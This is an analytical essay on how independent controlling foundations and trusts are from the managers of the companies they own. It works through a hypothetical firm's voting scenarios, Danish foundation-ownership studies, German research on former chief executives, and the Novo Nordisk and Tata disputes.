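Delaware judges used to look mainly for financial ties or something close to a blood relationship. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Independence of Directors* (2019) describes how they came to consider whether weaker social and business ties could together create a feeling of obligation. It also notes that the Kruse family as a whole mentored Rankin, rather than Paul Kruse personally. So a trustee may feel indebted to a company's leadership in general, and may still feel that way after the chief executive is replaced.

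The judges were asking whether one director could fairly decide to sue another, a decision that gratitude makes very hard. Gratitude probably matters much less when a trustee votes on a budget. But if Halden's chief executive suggested the professor for the trust, and three years later the trustees are discussing whether the chief executive should go, the professor's position is closer to Rankin's than to that of a trustee voting on a budget.

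Ambition can make a member more or less vigilant. Fama and Jensen think it makes outside directors of listed companies more vigilant. Most of these directors are managers or hold important posts elsewhere, and their reputations suffer if a board fails so badly that a takeover follows. Lehigh University likewise says that a director who misses a problem may lose the chance of other board seats. This incentive works only if outsiders can see the failure. Halden has no share price and no prospect of a hostile takeover, so a lax trustee could keep a good reputation for years.

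People at Halden itself may be best placed to offer that trustee another post. A supervisory board member might hope to join the trust, as several of Bosch's did, and a trustee might want another term. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that career hopes matter much in Danish foundations, where directors are 64 on average, nearly ten years older than directors of investor-owned companies. Their comparison is a good reason to discount the motive for retired people, but it offers little reassurance about a serving executive of 52 who sits on the control body and hopes to become chief executive.

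### What a few insiders do to a vote

Suppose Halden's managers want to buy the rival for €300 million, and the purchase would be a mistake. Stopping it takes six of the ten votes. Each outside appointee votes to stop it with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and every insider votes with the managers.

With no insiders, six of the ten members must vote against the purchase to stop it, and the chance that they do is about 85 percent. With two insiders, six of the eight outsiders must vote against it, and the chance falls to about 55 percent. With three, six of the seven must do so, and the chance is about 33 percent. Three insiders are well short of a majority, but each leaves one fewer member who might supply the six votes needed. If the rule requires six votes regardless of attendance, an insider who leaves the room has the same effect as one who stays and votes with the managers.

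Insiders help when the managers are right. If each outsider wrongly opposes a good purchase with probability 0.3, ten outsiders block it about 5 percent of the time, and a trust with three insiders does so less than 1 percent of the time. On these assumptions, three insiders prevent a few mistaken refusals at Halden but let through about 60 percent of the bad purchases that ten outsiders would have stopped.

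The result depends on how people behave, as the table shows.

| Chance of stopping a bad purchase | No insiders | Two insiders | Three insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders always back management | 85% | 55% | 33% |
| Each insider dissents one time in five | 85% | 65% | 51% |
| One outsider always sides with management | 73% | 33% | 12% |
| Management needs six votes to go ahead | 95% | 81% | 65% |

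Occasional dissent by insiders helps a lot if it comes on important votes. Rankin's vote on splitting two jobs did not persuade the court that he could be impartial about a lawsuit. If Halden's insiders dissent on minor matters but vote together on major ones, the 33 percent figure is the right one for the major votes.

The third row shows how relying on insiders for information affects the vote. An outsider who defers to the former finance chief because the chief knows most about the rival has the same effect as another insider. With three insiders and two such outsiders, the trust cannot stop the purchase.

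The last row concerns the chair. With three insiders, the trust stops the purchase 33 percent of the time if stopping it takes six votes, and 65 percent of the time if approving it takes six. A chair who can choose which question to put to a vote therefore has a great deal of power without persuading anyone. A chair who kept half of the contested plans from a vote would cut the 33 percent to about 16.

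The seven outsiders can also meet beforehand and agree to vote as their majority decides. They then stop the purchase about 87 percent of the time, slightly more often than ten outsiders voting separately.

If Bosch's partners have equal votes and decide by simple majority, changing from three insiders among ten partners to two among nine would raise the chance of overruling management from 33 percent to 65 percent. Part of the increase comes from having fewer partners, since a majority then takes five votes instead of six.

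### Which overlap opens which channel

| Kind of overlap | How it makes the control body more dependent |
|---|---|
| Current executive as member | Controls much of the information, lobbies from inside, judges decisions still under way, and needs the company for a career |
| Former executive as member | Identifies with the company, defends old decisions, and may owe a career to people still there |
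| Dual seat | Reviews plans already approved on the company's board, and shares its habits of thought |
| Member whom management proposed or vetted | May feel grateful, and may want another term |
| Former executive as guest or adviser | Shapes what members hear, without a vote |

Replacing every insider with an outside appointee would address most of what the table lists, but some dependence would remain. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) explain that people who meet the usual definition of an independent director, with no past or present link to the company or its managers, should be more dispassionate about a chief executive's proposals. But the chief executive's staff will still write the papers that describe those proposals, and can still lobby the appointees. If the chief executive suggested their appointment, they may also be grateful, and a group of ten outsiders can still fall into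 groupthink.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Director Independence Reconceived* (2024) points out that some of the most scandal-ridden companies had boards made up mostly of directors with no ties to management. This shows that independence is not sufficient to prevent scandals, though it may still help. Most large American companies have mostly independent boards, so we would expect many scandals to happen at such companies anyway.

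The usual definition also misses some ties. In 2003 a committee of Oracle's board investigated allegations of insider trading by other directors and asked a Delaware court to end the lawsuits over those allegations. The judge, Strine, required the committee to prove its independence, and it failed. Willkie's *Delaware Chancery Court Emphasizes Social and Institutional Connections* (2003) attributes this to the many links that the committee's members and the directors under investigation had with Stanford University. The ruling did not require proof that the committee was actually biased. A trust that recruits its outsiders from one university or one circle of business leaders could have the same problem.

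Removing insiders could also make the outsiders worse at their job, if they lose the only colleagues who can tell them what a management paper leaves out. If that cut each outsider's chance of spotting a bad purchase from 0.7 to 0.5, a trust of ten outsiders would stop the purchase only 38 percent of the time. A trust of eight outsiders and two insiders would stop it 55 percent of the time, even if the insiders always voted the wrong way, as long as they kept the outsiders well informed.

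## Do companies do better when the controlling body is kept separate?

The 33 percent chance that Halden's trust stops a bad purchase depends on invented voting habits. Real evidence has to come from comparing many control bodies that differ in how close they are to their companies, and Denmark has enough of them. In Hansmann and Thomsen's data for 2003 to 2008, every member of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board at 39 percent of companies. At 7 percent, the two boards had no members in common.

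Their 2013 study covers 113 companies. They started with a government list of about 1,100 foundations and kept those that held more than half of the votes in a company with at least 50 employees, 30 million kroner in assets (about $6 million) or 40 million kroner in sales. They then asked whether companies with a more distant foundation earn more.

### Six points for distance

Managerial distance is a score from 0 to 6, with one point for each feature in the table that a foundation has. The average score was 2.2. The last two columns show the average return on assets, which is a company's profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything it owns.

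| Feature | The foundation gets a point if | Share with the point | Return without it | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two of its directors sit on the company's board | 41% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Outside ownership | It owns less than 100 percent of the company's capital | 42% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Listed shares | The other shares trade on the stock exchange | 13% | 4.3% | 10.6% |
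| Multiple companies | It owns more than one company | 27% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| Physical separation | Its office has a different address from the company's | 24% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Charitable purpose | Its charter names a general charitable purpose | 73% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

Hansmann and Thomsen give a reason for each point. A foundation board that shares few directors with the company does not have to review its own work. Outside shareholders may complain when profits fall, and a share price lets everyone see how the company is doing. A foundation that owns two companies can compare them, and could sell one. A separate office keeps the directors away from the managers' lobbying, and a charity to support gives them a use for the profits.

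Five of the six gaps in return are statistically significant, all except the one for charitable purpose. But Hansmann and Thomsen do not believe that a foundation could nearly double its company's return by removing one shared director. Large companies are more likely to have these features and also tend to earn more, so the raw averages do not isolate the effect of any one feature.

### What a point is worth

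Hansmann and Thomsen ran a regression that controls for company size, debt, industry and year. Each extra point on their scale of separation was associated with a return on assets 0.99 percentage points higher. The standard error is 0.34, so the data are consistent with a difference of about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The average company's return was 5.1 percent, so a difference of 0.99 points is large.

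Suppose Halden has €400 million in assets and earns €20 million a year before interest and tax, a return of 5 percent. Its trust scores one point for outside ownership, because others own nearly all the capital. It gets none for board separation, because four of its members sit on the supervisory board. If two of them left the board, the score would rise to 2, and Halden would earn about €4 million more a year if it followed the average pattern. That assumes that more distance between trust and company causes higher profit, and that a point for board separation is worth as much as a point for a separate office.

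The 2013 study suggests that board separation matters more. Hansmann and Thomsen used stepwise regression, a procedure that adds or removes features one at a time and keeps those that pass a statistical threshold. When they added features, only board separation passed, with a gain of 2.4 points. When they removed features, board separation (2.1 points) and outside ownership (1.8 points) remained. Stepwise regression tends to exaggerate the importance of the features it keeps, so these figures are probably too high.

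The overall result held after controlling for the founding family's presence, the company's age, and the size and independence of the boards. It was stronger among the larger half of the companies, but close to zero among the 67 companies that a foundation owned outright (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.65).

Hansmann and Thomsen infer that the features work in combination. Another possibility is that keeping the controlling body separate improves performance only where other shareholders monitor the company. That would matter a great deal for companies like Halden and Bosch, which only technically earn the point for outside ownership. Their main outside owner is a charity without votes, and a charity that accepts whatever dividend it receives is a poor substitute for a minority shareholder who complains.

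### Can a control body be too far away?

Hansmann and Thomsen expected that some distance between a foundation's board and its company would help but too much would hurt, since a very remote board would probably not govern the company well. They therefore grouped the companies by the share of each foundation's board that came from the company it controlled.

Companies with a little overlap did best, with an average return of 9.4 percent. In this group, up to a quarter of the board overlapped, which usually means one or two people. Every group with more overlap averaged between 4.0 and 4.5 percent. Companies with no overlap averaged 3.5 percent, slightly worse than those where everyone on the foundation's board sat on both boards.

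This fits the idea that a control body needs one or two people who know what is happening inside the company. But the evidence that having none is worse is thin. The group without overlap makes up 7 percent of the observations, or roughly eight companies over five years, so a couple of badly run ones could have lowered its average. The averages also aren't adjusted for size or industry. In a 2018 version of the study, Hansmann and Thomsen report that the overall pattern is only weakly significant once they adjust for the same company appearing several times, although the peak at low overlap remains.

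At the end of 2024, nine of the ten partners in Bosch's trust also sat on one of the company's two boards, which is far from the peak. To bring the overlap down to a quarter, at most two of the ten could hold board seats.

### Does distance bring profit, or profit distance?

A profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation, list its shares, or give the foundation money to buy a second company, so the separation may be a result of the profit rather than its cause.

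If every foundation had chosen the degree of separation that suited it best, comparing their companies would show little. Hansmann and Thomsen argue against this possibility, partly on the basis of conversations with foundation directors. Few directors had thought much about how separate the boards should be. The arrangements seemed to reflect family history, the founder's friends and the wording of old charters, so Hansmann and Thomsen treat them as close to random.

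Among 84 companies whose distance scores for 1998 were also calculated, each additional point went with a return 1.16 percentage points higher in 2003 to 2008. A company's 1998 profit predicted neither its later profit nor its later distance score. If profits drove distance, the average distance score should have fallen when the average return dropped from 5.6 to 4.3 percent as the financial crisis began, but it rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3.

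These tests make it less likely that higher profits lead to separation, but they can't rule out a common cause. A careful founder might have built a good company and also insisted on a separate board. Foundations rarely change their structure, so the 1998 score is nearly the same as the later one, and any lasting company trait that favored both separation and profit would produce the same result. Hansmann and Thomsen also acknowledge that profit in a single year is a noisy measure.

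Danish banks come closer to an experiment, because the law imposed the overlap. The foundations that controlled the converted savings banks had to fill more than half of their own board seats with people from the bank's board. Parliament removed the requirement in 2011, after several of the banks had failed and early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research had appeared. But there was no comparison group of similar banks with separate boards, so the failures aren't enough to determine how much the overlap contributed.

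### Who gets replaced

A control body's most direct power over managers is to have them replaced, and distance seems to matter here too. In the 2013 study, each extra point on the distance score nearly doubled the odds that a company changed its chief executive in a given year. Low profits also made a change more likely where distance was high, but had no detectable effect at a score of zero.

This is what we would expect if closeness protects managers. But only 6.5 percent of chief executives left each year, so the dataset contains only about 39 changes. Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell dismissals from retirements and did not know the executives' ages, so companies with distant foundations may simply have had older chief executives.

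The low rate is typical of foundation-owned companies. In *The Governance of Industrial Foundations*, Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues (2014) compared 230 to 319 such companies a year with thousands of other Danish companies from 2003 to 2011. They found that executives and directors left less often at the foundation-owned companies, where half of the directors had served for at least twelve years, against 41 percent elsewhere.

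Foundation-owned companies were more likely to replace directors after a loss, but no more likely to replace executives. Børsting and colleagues describe two mistakes, dismissing a good manager too early and keeping a bad one too long. Long tenure avoids the first but risks the second, and the pattern after losses is at least a hint that these companies keep bad managers too long.

The lower executive turnover at foundation-owned companies depends on adjusting for differences between these companies and others. In the raw figures, at least one executive left in 15 percent of years at foundation-owned companies and in 11 percent at others, but foundation-owned companies are larger and have more executives who might leave. The sample also includes any company in which a foundation held shares, however few, and a foundation with a small stake has little say over who runs the company.

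### The 2018 version

The figures here come from the November 2018 text of Hansmann and Thomsen's study, which they revised before the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published it in 2021. In the published version, the score is called the Foundation Governance Index. The feature "outside ownership" became "private ownership", which gives a point only if the other shares do not trade on the stock exchange. A company can't earn points for both private ownership and listed shares, so the highest possible score fell to 5.

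| | 2013 study | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 113 | 110 |
| Highest possible score | 6 | 5 |
| Gain in return on assets for each point | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Gain for each point of the 1998 score | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Gain from board separation by itself | 2.1 to 2.4 | 1.3, possibly chance |
| Odds of a new chief executive, for each point | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

The main result barely changed, but the result for board separation weakened considerably. When Hansmann and Thomsen entered all six features at once, the gain from board separation was 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.85, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of nearly 3 points. Only private ownership was even weakly significant. They conclude that the features matter as a bundle, which is reasonable because the effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate.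 But the best Danish study no longer clearly shows that shared directors are the problem.

Hansmann and Thomsen also ran a fixed-effects regression, which compares each company with itself in other years and so removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a careful founder. The estimated gain for each point of distance fell to 0.06, with a standard error of 0.98. This estimate is too imprecise to show that distance has no effect. Few foundations changed their structure in the five years, so the test had little variation to use, and its margin of error easily includes the original estimate. Hansmann and Thomsen set the test aside because the model as a whole explained too little.

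Two other results don't fit well with the simple idea that more separation is better. Just over a third of the foundations had their own chief executive, which seems like a sign of independence, yet their companies earned 2.8 points less. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a chief executive who deals with the company full-time may come to identify with it and influence the foundation's board to do the same. In the 2013 study, they had tried a similar feature as a seventh point but dropped it because it added no predictive power.

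The other is that companies earned about 2.5 points more when someone with the founder's surname sat on the foundation's board. A relative is not a neutral outsider but may be independent of the managers. If the result is real, it suggests that independence from management in particular helps, and that a tie to the founder can help too.

### Comparisons with other kinds of owner

Most research on foundation-owned companies compares them with companies under other owners. In Denmark the average returns have been similar. Hansmann and Thomsen found that from 2003 to 2008 the average return on equity (profit as a percentage of the owners' capital) was 11.1 percent for foundation-owned companies and 12.7 percent for listed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

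They caution that foreign buyers often take over the most profitable companies not owned by foundations, which then drop out of the comparison. A foundation-owned company that is short of capital may also fund only its best projects, and so report a high return while passing up other good projects.

German evidence is slightly less favorable. Draheim and Franke (2017) compared German foundation-owned companies with family firms and found somewhat weaker financial performance, more cautious borrowing, and similar wages and hiring. Block (2020) examines how performance varies with the foundation's purpose, a stock market listing and the family's involvement, but not with whether the foundation shares people with its company. A German company that wants to know how its dual seats affect performance still has to rely mainly on Danish data.

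The broadest recent comparison is an international study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025). It matched listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2020. Return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher at the foundation-owned companies. Schröder and Thomsen do not claim that foundation ownership always causes better performance, since founders choose it for their own reasons.

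One of their results conflicts with the Danish score. Among foundation-owned companies, those with listed shares earned 3.4 points less than similar private ones. Hansmann and Thomsen add a point to the score for listed shares, and the listed companies in their Danish sample earned far more than the rest. But that advantage was no longer significant once they allowed for the other features, so listing may be a sign of success in Denmark rather than a source of it.

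Both Børsting and colleagues and Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge funding from several foundations, including the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations. This is a reason to read claims that foundation ownership works well with some caution. It is less of a concern for the research on distance between foundations and their companies, which implies that many are too close.

The Danish sample also leaves out control bodies designed by the managers they are meant to control, which ought to worry us more. Danish foundations generally began as gifts from owners who are long dead. Hansmann and Thomsen cite two studies as evidence that Dutch managers have used foundations to entrench themselves: Roosenboom and van der Goot (2003), on takeover defences and the value of newly listed Dutch companies, and de Jong and colleagues (2007), on the supermarket group Royal Ahold. Managers who design such a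 body probably intend it to be close to them. An estimate from Danish foundations, whose overlaps arose largely by accident, may therefore understate the harm of overlap.

### Distance from whom?

The point for board separation depends on who currently sits on both boards, not on where people used to work. Halden's trust would get the point even if all ten trustees were retired Halden managers, as long as none sat on the supervisory board. It would not get the point if all ten were outsiders who also sat on the supervisory board.

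The Danish evidence is mainly about dual seats, with little on former executives and almost nothing on members whom management proposed. At Bosch, it supports reducing the number of partners on the supervisory board more directly than it supports removing a former finance chief from the trust.

American research usually measures independence differently, by whether a director works for the company, and has found no consistent link between independent directors and performance. Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations. American companies may already have chosen the boards that suited them, which would hide any effect. Foundation directors may also be more independent, because nobody outside can remove them for business reasons. They also note in the 2013 study that most foundation directors owe their loyalty to a separate organization, and that Danish prosecutors have charged some for favoring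 the company at the foundation's expense. A trust like Halden's could in principle copy that separation of duties, but only if its members had something other than the company to be loyal to.

### Profit as the test

Danish foundation directors can't keep the company's profits for themselves, but they have a reason to want them, because the money lets the foundation give more to research or the arts. A trust like Bosch's receives almost none of the profits. Separating its members from management might make them more objective without making them care more about profit.

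Higher profit may be the wrong result to look for when a control body has a mission. Suppose Halden's charter requires it to sell affordable pumps in poor regions, and the managers want to drop that line because it loses €4 million a year. An independent trust refuses, so Halden's return on assets stays at 5 percent instead of rising to 6. In a regression like Hansmann and Thomsen's, that trust looks worse than one that let the managers drop the line.

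The findings on chief executives probably carry over better than the findings on profit, because a body that is unwilling to replace a manager will struggle to enforce any goal, whether profit or cheap pumps.

Researchers have begun to look at other outcomes. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), Schröder and Thomsen report that listed foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social scores than similar companies, and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement. This suggests that foundations can pursue aims other than profit. But like most of the profit studies, this one compares kinds of owner, so it can't show whether a more separate foundation does this better than one that shares directors with the company.

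A mission also changes whose influence matters most. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2025) argue that legal reforms should prioritize independence from investors in the business over independence from donors or founders. Hansmann and Thomsen's score does nearly the opposite. It gives a point for having outside shareholders, on the grounds that they press the foundation to care about profit. That pressure helps if the aim is a higher return, but at Halden the outside shareholders would be the first to question selling pumps at a loss.

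## What do former executives contribute, and do they side with management?

The dispute over Halden's cheap pumps depends on the managers' figure for the line's losses, €4 million a year. The retired judge on the trust can ask whether that is right. The former finance chief remembers that Halden divides head-office costs among its products by units sold, and that the cheap pumps sell in huge numbers. He works out that dropping the line would shift €3 million of those costs to other products, so it would save the company only €1 million a year.

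The best argument for insiders is that a former executive can assess what management tells the trust, and the judge can't. An outside accountant could have found the same thing in a few weeks, but only if somebody had thought to ask. However, the other trustees can't know whether he would have spoken up if he had disliked the cheap pumps. His knowledge of the company also dates from the year he left.

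Insiders also know the business. Andres, Fernau and Theissen (2013), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, point out that a retiring chief executive has expertise in the company and its industry, and relationships with suppliers, customers, large owners and creditors. But a former chief executive may find it hard to stop running the company. Chief Executive's *When Is it Wise to Retain Former CEOs on the Board?* describes how Michael Ruettgers gave up the top job at the data-storage company EMC in 2001 and stayed on as chairman. He indicated that he would be less involved in routine operations, but months later he was still regularly attending the weekly operations meetings.

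Former executives also bring authority. When someone who ran the company for a decade says that the chief executive is wrong, the other members of the control body tend to believe it, whereas they can easily dismiss an outsider's doubts as inexperience. But if the other members defer to a former chief executive, the body relies on one person's judgment.

### Votes for people close to the company

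The Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward-ownership, goes further than defending a few seats for insiders. It holds that a company's votes belong with people closely connected to it, such as those who run it or work there. It says these stewards should pass the votes on to suitable successors and never sell them, and that profits should serve the company's purpose. In its view, the danger comes from distant owners who know little about the business and can leave whenever they like.

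Overlap makes good sense for a design studio with ten employees, all of whom could be stewards. If they take on a bad client, they work the weekends themselves. Fama and Jensen's case for separating decisions from oversight is weakest when the people who make the decisions bear the consequences.

The steward-ownership principle that people close to a company should hold its votes is harder to apply to a company with 400,000 employees, where somebody has to choose the handful who will hold them. Closeness does not explain Bosch's choice. A machinist at a plant facing closure is at least as close to the company as a member of the management board, and has more to lose, yet the trust's recent members have included executives and no works council members. Steward-ownership gives a reason to keep votes away from investors, but it leaves open who should check the stewards, and no investor can buy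 them out if they manage badly.

### Former chief executives on German supervisory boards

Critics of insiders usually claim that former executives protect their old colleagues. Germany is a good place to test this because its chief executives have often joined the supervisory board on retirement. Andres and colleagues followed 150 listed companies from 1998 to 2007. At 62 of them, a former chief executive sat on the supervisory board for at least a year, and chaired it in about three-fifths of those years. Bosch's chairs have made the same move, although most of the companies in the study had no trust above the board.

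Andres and colleagues first studied management pay, which the supervisory board sets. When a former chief executive chaired the board, each member of the management board earned about €125,000 to €150,000 more a year, compared with average pay of €944,000. This estimate accounts for size, profit and lasting differences between companies. The gap was larger the longer the chair and the current managers had served together, which is consistent with favoritism towards old colleagues.

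Andres and colleagues then compared average management board pay before and after a chief executive left, excluding chief executives the board had fired. Pay rose by about €540,000 when he moved to the supervisory board and €280,000 when he left the company, but that difference could have been due to chance. After controlling for other influences, they found that pay rose by about €300,000 more when the departing chief executive became chair, a statistically significant result.

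Companies that invite a retiring chief executive to stay are probably doing well, and such companies may raise pay anyway. The controls can only partly rule this out. Still, the link with years served together is hard to explain without personal ties.

Shareholders did not seem to mind chief executives staying on as overseers. Over the 61 days around the announcement, shares did 5.3 percent better than expected when the chief executive was staying as an overseer and 5.3 percent worse when he was leaving. Other events during those 61 days could have affected share prices, and over shorter periods the gain from staying was too small to distinguish from chance. Andres and colleagues found no reliable difference in share prices over the following year. Profits hardly differed either, apart from weak evidence of a better return on equity where the chief executive stayed.

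They conclude that the practice should not worry shareholders, and that protecting shareholders cannot justify the 2009 law that made former executives of listed companies wait two years before joining the supervisory board. That goes somewhat too far. The extra pay came to less than €1 million a year for a whole management board, which would barely change a large company's profits, so normal profits do not prove that the overseer was strict. They also measured profits only up to two years after the change, and if a chair stopped his successor from closing a failing division, the damage might take five years to appear.

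Keeping a failing executive does a company much more harm than overpaying one, and the evidence suggests that former chief executives did not protect old colleagues in this way. Andres and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bresser and Valle Thiele, which found that a chief executive was more likely to lose the job over poor results when a former chief executive chaired the supervisory board. So German ex-chiefs may have been generous with pay but quick to dismiss.

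Other research is mixed. Of two German studies of company value and profits, one found some evidence that having a former chief executive as chair did harm, and the other found no significant relationship. *Former CEO Directors* (Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan, 2011) found that companies benefited on average from bringing former chief executives back as directors. It also found that the more successful and powerful ones were more likely to return, so a company that brings back a mediocre one shouldn't expect the average benefit.

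Fiss reported in 2006 that executives at German companies with concentrated ownership earned less when a former chief executive chaired the board. A powerful owner may keep the chair from being generous with pay. But this works only if the chair does not also lead the owner, and at a company like Bosch the same former executive leads both the supervisory board and the trust that holds the votes.

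Publicity may restrain former executives as well. Soon after Jürgen Weber moved from chief executive of Lufthansa to chair of its supervisory board, the board proposed doubling its members' base pay and tripling the chair's. Shareholders approved, but the press accused the board of self-dealing, and Weber gave his raise to charity. Press criticism is much less likely to restrain a trust that meets in private and publishes no minutes.

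### Novo Nordisk: a former chief executive against the board

Former executives do not always protect their successors. Lars Rebien Sørensen ran Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, from 2000 to 2016. Since 2018 he has chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has 77 percent of the company's votes and about 28 percent of its capital. Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, who followed him as chief executive, still lost the job.

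Instead, with the share price falling since mid-2024, the foundation went to the company's board in 2025 to discuss "the need for an accelerated CEO succession" (*Novo Nordisk Foundation's Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*). The board and Jørgensen agreed that he would step down, and the foundation's Lars Rebien Sørensen joined board meetings as an observer. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Sørensen then pressed over the summer for a successor to be chosen faster, and the company named Mike Doustdar.

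The next dispute was between the foundation and the board. The board's chair, Helge Lund, said they disagreed about how much and how quickly to change its membership (Fortune, 2025). The foundation wanted sweeping changes at once, in support of Doustdar's strategy. BioPharma Dive quotes Sørensen as saying the board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the obesity market. On October 21, 2025, the company announced that Lund, his deputy and five independent directors would leave.

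Shareholders met on November 14 and elected Sørensen chair. The foundation's 77 percent of the votes settled the result in advance, and Novo Nordisk (2025) announced the elections without giving vote counts. Lund told the meeting that he and the foundation could not agree on governance principles or the board's future composition. Some investors protested. The news aggregator Particle reported in *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* that the Norwegian state's investment manager abstained and the California teachers' pension fund voted against the new directors.

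No one had held both chairs at once before, and critics worried that one person would have too much power. Three of the five directors elected by shareholders now also had posts at the foundation or its holding company. Under Hansmann and Thomsen's approach, this made the foundation less distant from the company, although the control body had taken over the board rather than being captured by managers.

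Sørensen said he would look after all shareholders' interests and that his two tasks were to support management's plan to regain the company's competitive lead and to prepare the way for the next chair. He expected to stay for two to three years, though the directors' first terms ran only to the annual meeting in March 2026. He also gave up the chair of the foundation's holding company, but Novo Holdings announced that his successor was Lars Green, another former Novo Nordisk executive.

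The case for insiders looks strong here, because Sørensen knew the industry and had the standing to tell a chief executive and a board that they were too slow. His victory in the vote doesn't show that he was right, since he could not have lost it.

It was also a relatively easy test of his independence. Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021, five years after he left, so he could blame the company's response to its American rivals without blaming himself. If Doustdar's plan fails, it would be harder for Sørensen to judge it independently, because the choice was partly his own. He hurried Doustdar's appointment along and became chair to support the plan.

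### Tata: a predecessor returns

Charitable trusts own about 66 percent of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's Tata Group. Ratan Tata led Tata Sons for more than two decades, according to Business Today's *Noel Tata’s Tata Group power play* (2026). Cyrus Mistry, whose family's companies held 18.37 percent of the shares, succeeded him in December 2012. Ratan Tata became chairman emeritus and continued to chair the trusts.

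According to the Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors* (2021), the trusts could nominate a third of the directors, and major decisions needed those nominees' support. During a board meeting in June 2016, the nominees stepped out to take instructions from Ratan Tata on whether Tata Power, a group company, should buy another energy business, although Tata Power had signed the deal 17 days earlier.

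On October 24, 2016, the board replaced Mistry as executive chairman and made Tata interim chairman. Tata Sons said that Mistry had lost the confidence of seven of the nine directors. It complained of weak investment discipline, slow progress on known problems, and his reluctance to accept the rights that the company's articles gave the trusts. It also alleged a conflict of interest over contracts awarded to his family's companies. Shareholders removed him as a director in February 2017.

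In court, however, Mistry's family companies alleged that Tata treated Tata Sons as his own business and that some decisions served his ego. Their examples from his time in charge included the purchase of the British steelmaker Corus, at what they called an inflated price, and the Nano, a small car that lost money year after year. By their account, a former chief executive had removed a successor who threatened his legacy.

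The first tribunal rejected the claims in July 2018, finding no evidence that the board had removed Mistry because of these old projects. It noted that Tata Steel had bid 608 pence a share for Corus against a rival's 603, and that Mistry had approved the purchase as a director. The appeal tribunal reversed the decision in December 2019 and ordered his reinstatement, but in March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons.

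Nobody in the case accused Ratan Tata of being too lenient with Mistry, his successor. The courts had to decide whether the majority had oppressed minority shareholders, which does not settle why Tata acted as he did. He may have thought Mistry was a poor manager, wanted to defend his own old projects, wanted to defend the trusts' power, or had more than one of these motives.

In August 2022, Tata Sons shareholders voted to bar anyone who chairs either of the two main trusts from also chairing the company, as Rediff's *Tata Sons shareholders want separate chairpersons for company, Tata Trusts* (2022) reported. According to Business Standard, the apparent reason was to formalize a separation that Tata had "ordinarily followed" since 2012. The exception was the period after Mistry's removal, when Ratan Tata chaired both. The same rule at Novo Nordisk would have kept Sørensen from chairing the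 company, but not from pushing out the previous board.

The rule also does not stop a trust's chair from sitting on the company's board. Noel Tata became chair of the trusts after Ratan Tata's death in 2024 and joined the board of Tata Sons soon afterwards. In 2026 he opposed a third term for N. Chandrasekaran, the executive chairman. On September 17 the board reappointed Chandrasekaran for five years, by four votes to one according to *No relief for Tata Trusts* (Joshi, 2026). Noel Tata cast the only vote against. Venu Srinivasan, the trusts' other nominee, voted in favor, and the acting chair cast a tie-breaking vote.

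The trusts called Chandrasekaran's reappointment invalid because the articles require the support of a majority of their nominees. The Hitavada's *Tata Trusts challenges Chandrasekaran’s reappointment* (2026) quotes their statement: "Majority amongst two is two and not one." They sued, but on November 27 the Bombay High Court refused to halt the next board meeting and set a hearing for January 21, 2027. Three days later the board approved a plan to list the company's shares, over Noel Tata's dissent. Rediff's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran used his casting vote as chairman.

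In 2016, Ratan Tata, a former head of Tata Sons, had the support of seven of the nine directors when the board removed the executive chairman. Ten years later, Noel Tata, a trust chair who had never run Tata Sons, could not persuade even the trusts' other nominee to help him block Chandrasekaran's reappointment. Ratan Tata's standing may have helped him, but the circumstances also differed. In 2026, India's central bank had just rejected Tata Sons' attempt to avoid a listing, which, according to The Hitavada's *Boardroom battle Tata Sons reappoints Chandrasekaran, but Trusts call resolution ‘illegal’* (2026), made directors keen to reassure investors by keeping Chandrasekaran.

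### Loyal to whom, or to what?

The German pay figures suggest that former chief executives are lenient with their old colleagues, while Sørensen and Ratan Tata turned against their successors. Both findings can hold because a former executive can be loyal to current management and to his own past strategy. The first loyalty makes him reluctant to hurt people he worked with, but the second makes him reluctant to see anyone undo his work and can set him against those same people.

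When German legislators introduced the two-year wait, their main worry was that former executives could keep current managers from correcting strategic mistakes from the former executives' own tenure, which they called "alarming". Andres and colleagues suggest that former executives' loyalty to their successors and to their own past strategy might even combine in an unspoken bargain, in which the former chief executive approves higher pay and his successor leaves the old strategy alone. Their data cannot show whether such bargains happen.

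The table shows what Halden's former finance chief would do if he acted on each loyalty alone. The foundry is the €60 million project he proposed in his last year.

| Decision before the trust | Loyal to current managers | Loyal to his own strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Managers want to close the foundry | Backs them | Resists |
| A new venture of the managers' own fails | Gives them more time | Wants them replaced |
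| Managers keep the foundry open and it loses money | Gives them more time | Gives them more time |

In the first two cases the former executive's loyalties conflict, so his vote depends on which is stronger. Novo Nordisk resembles the second case, and Tata resembles the first if Mistry's family companies were right. Both disputes became public because the former executive and his successor fell out.

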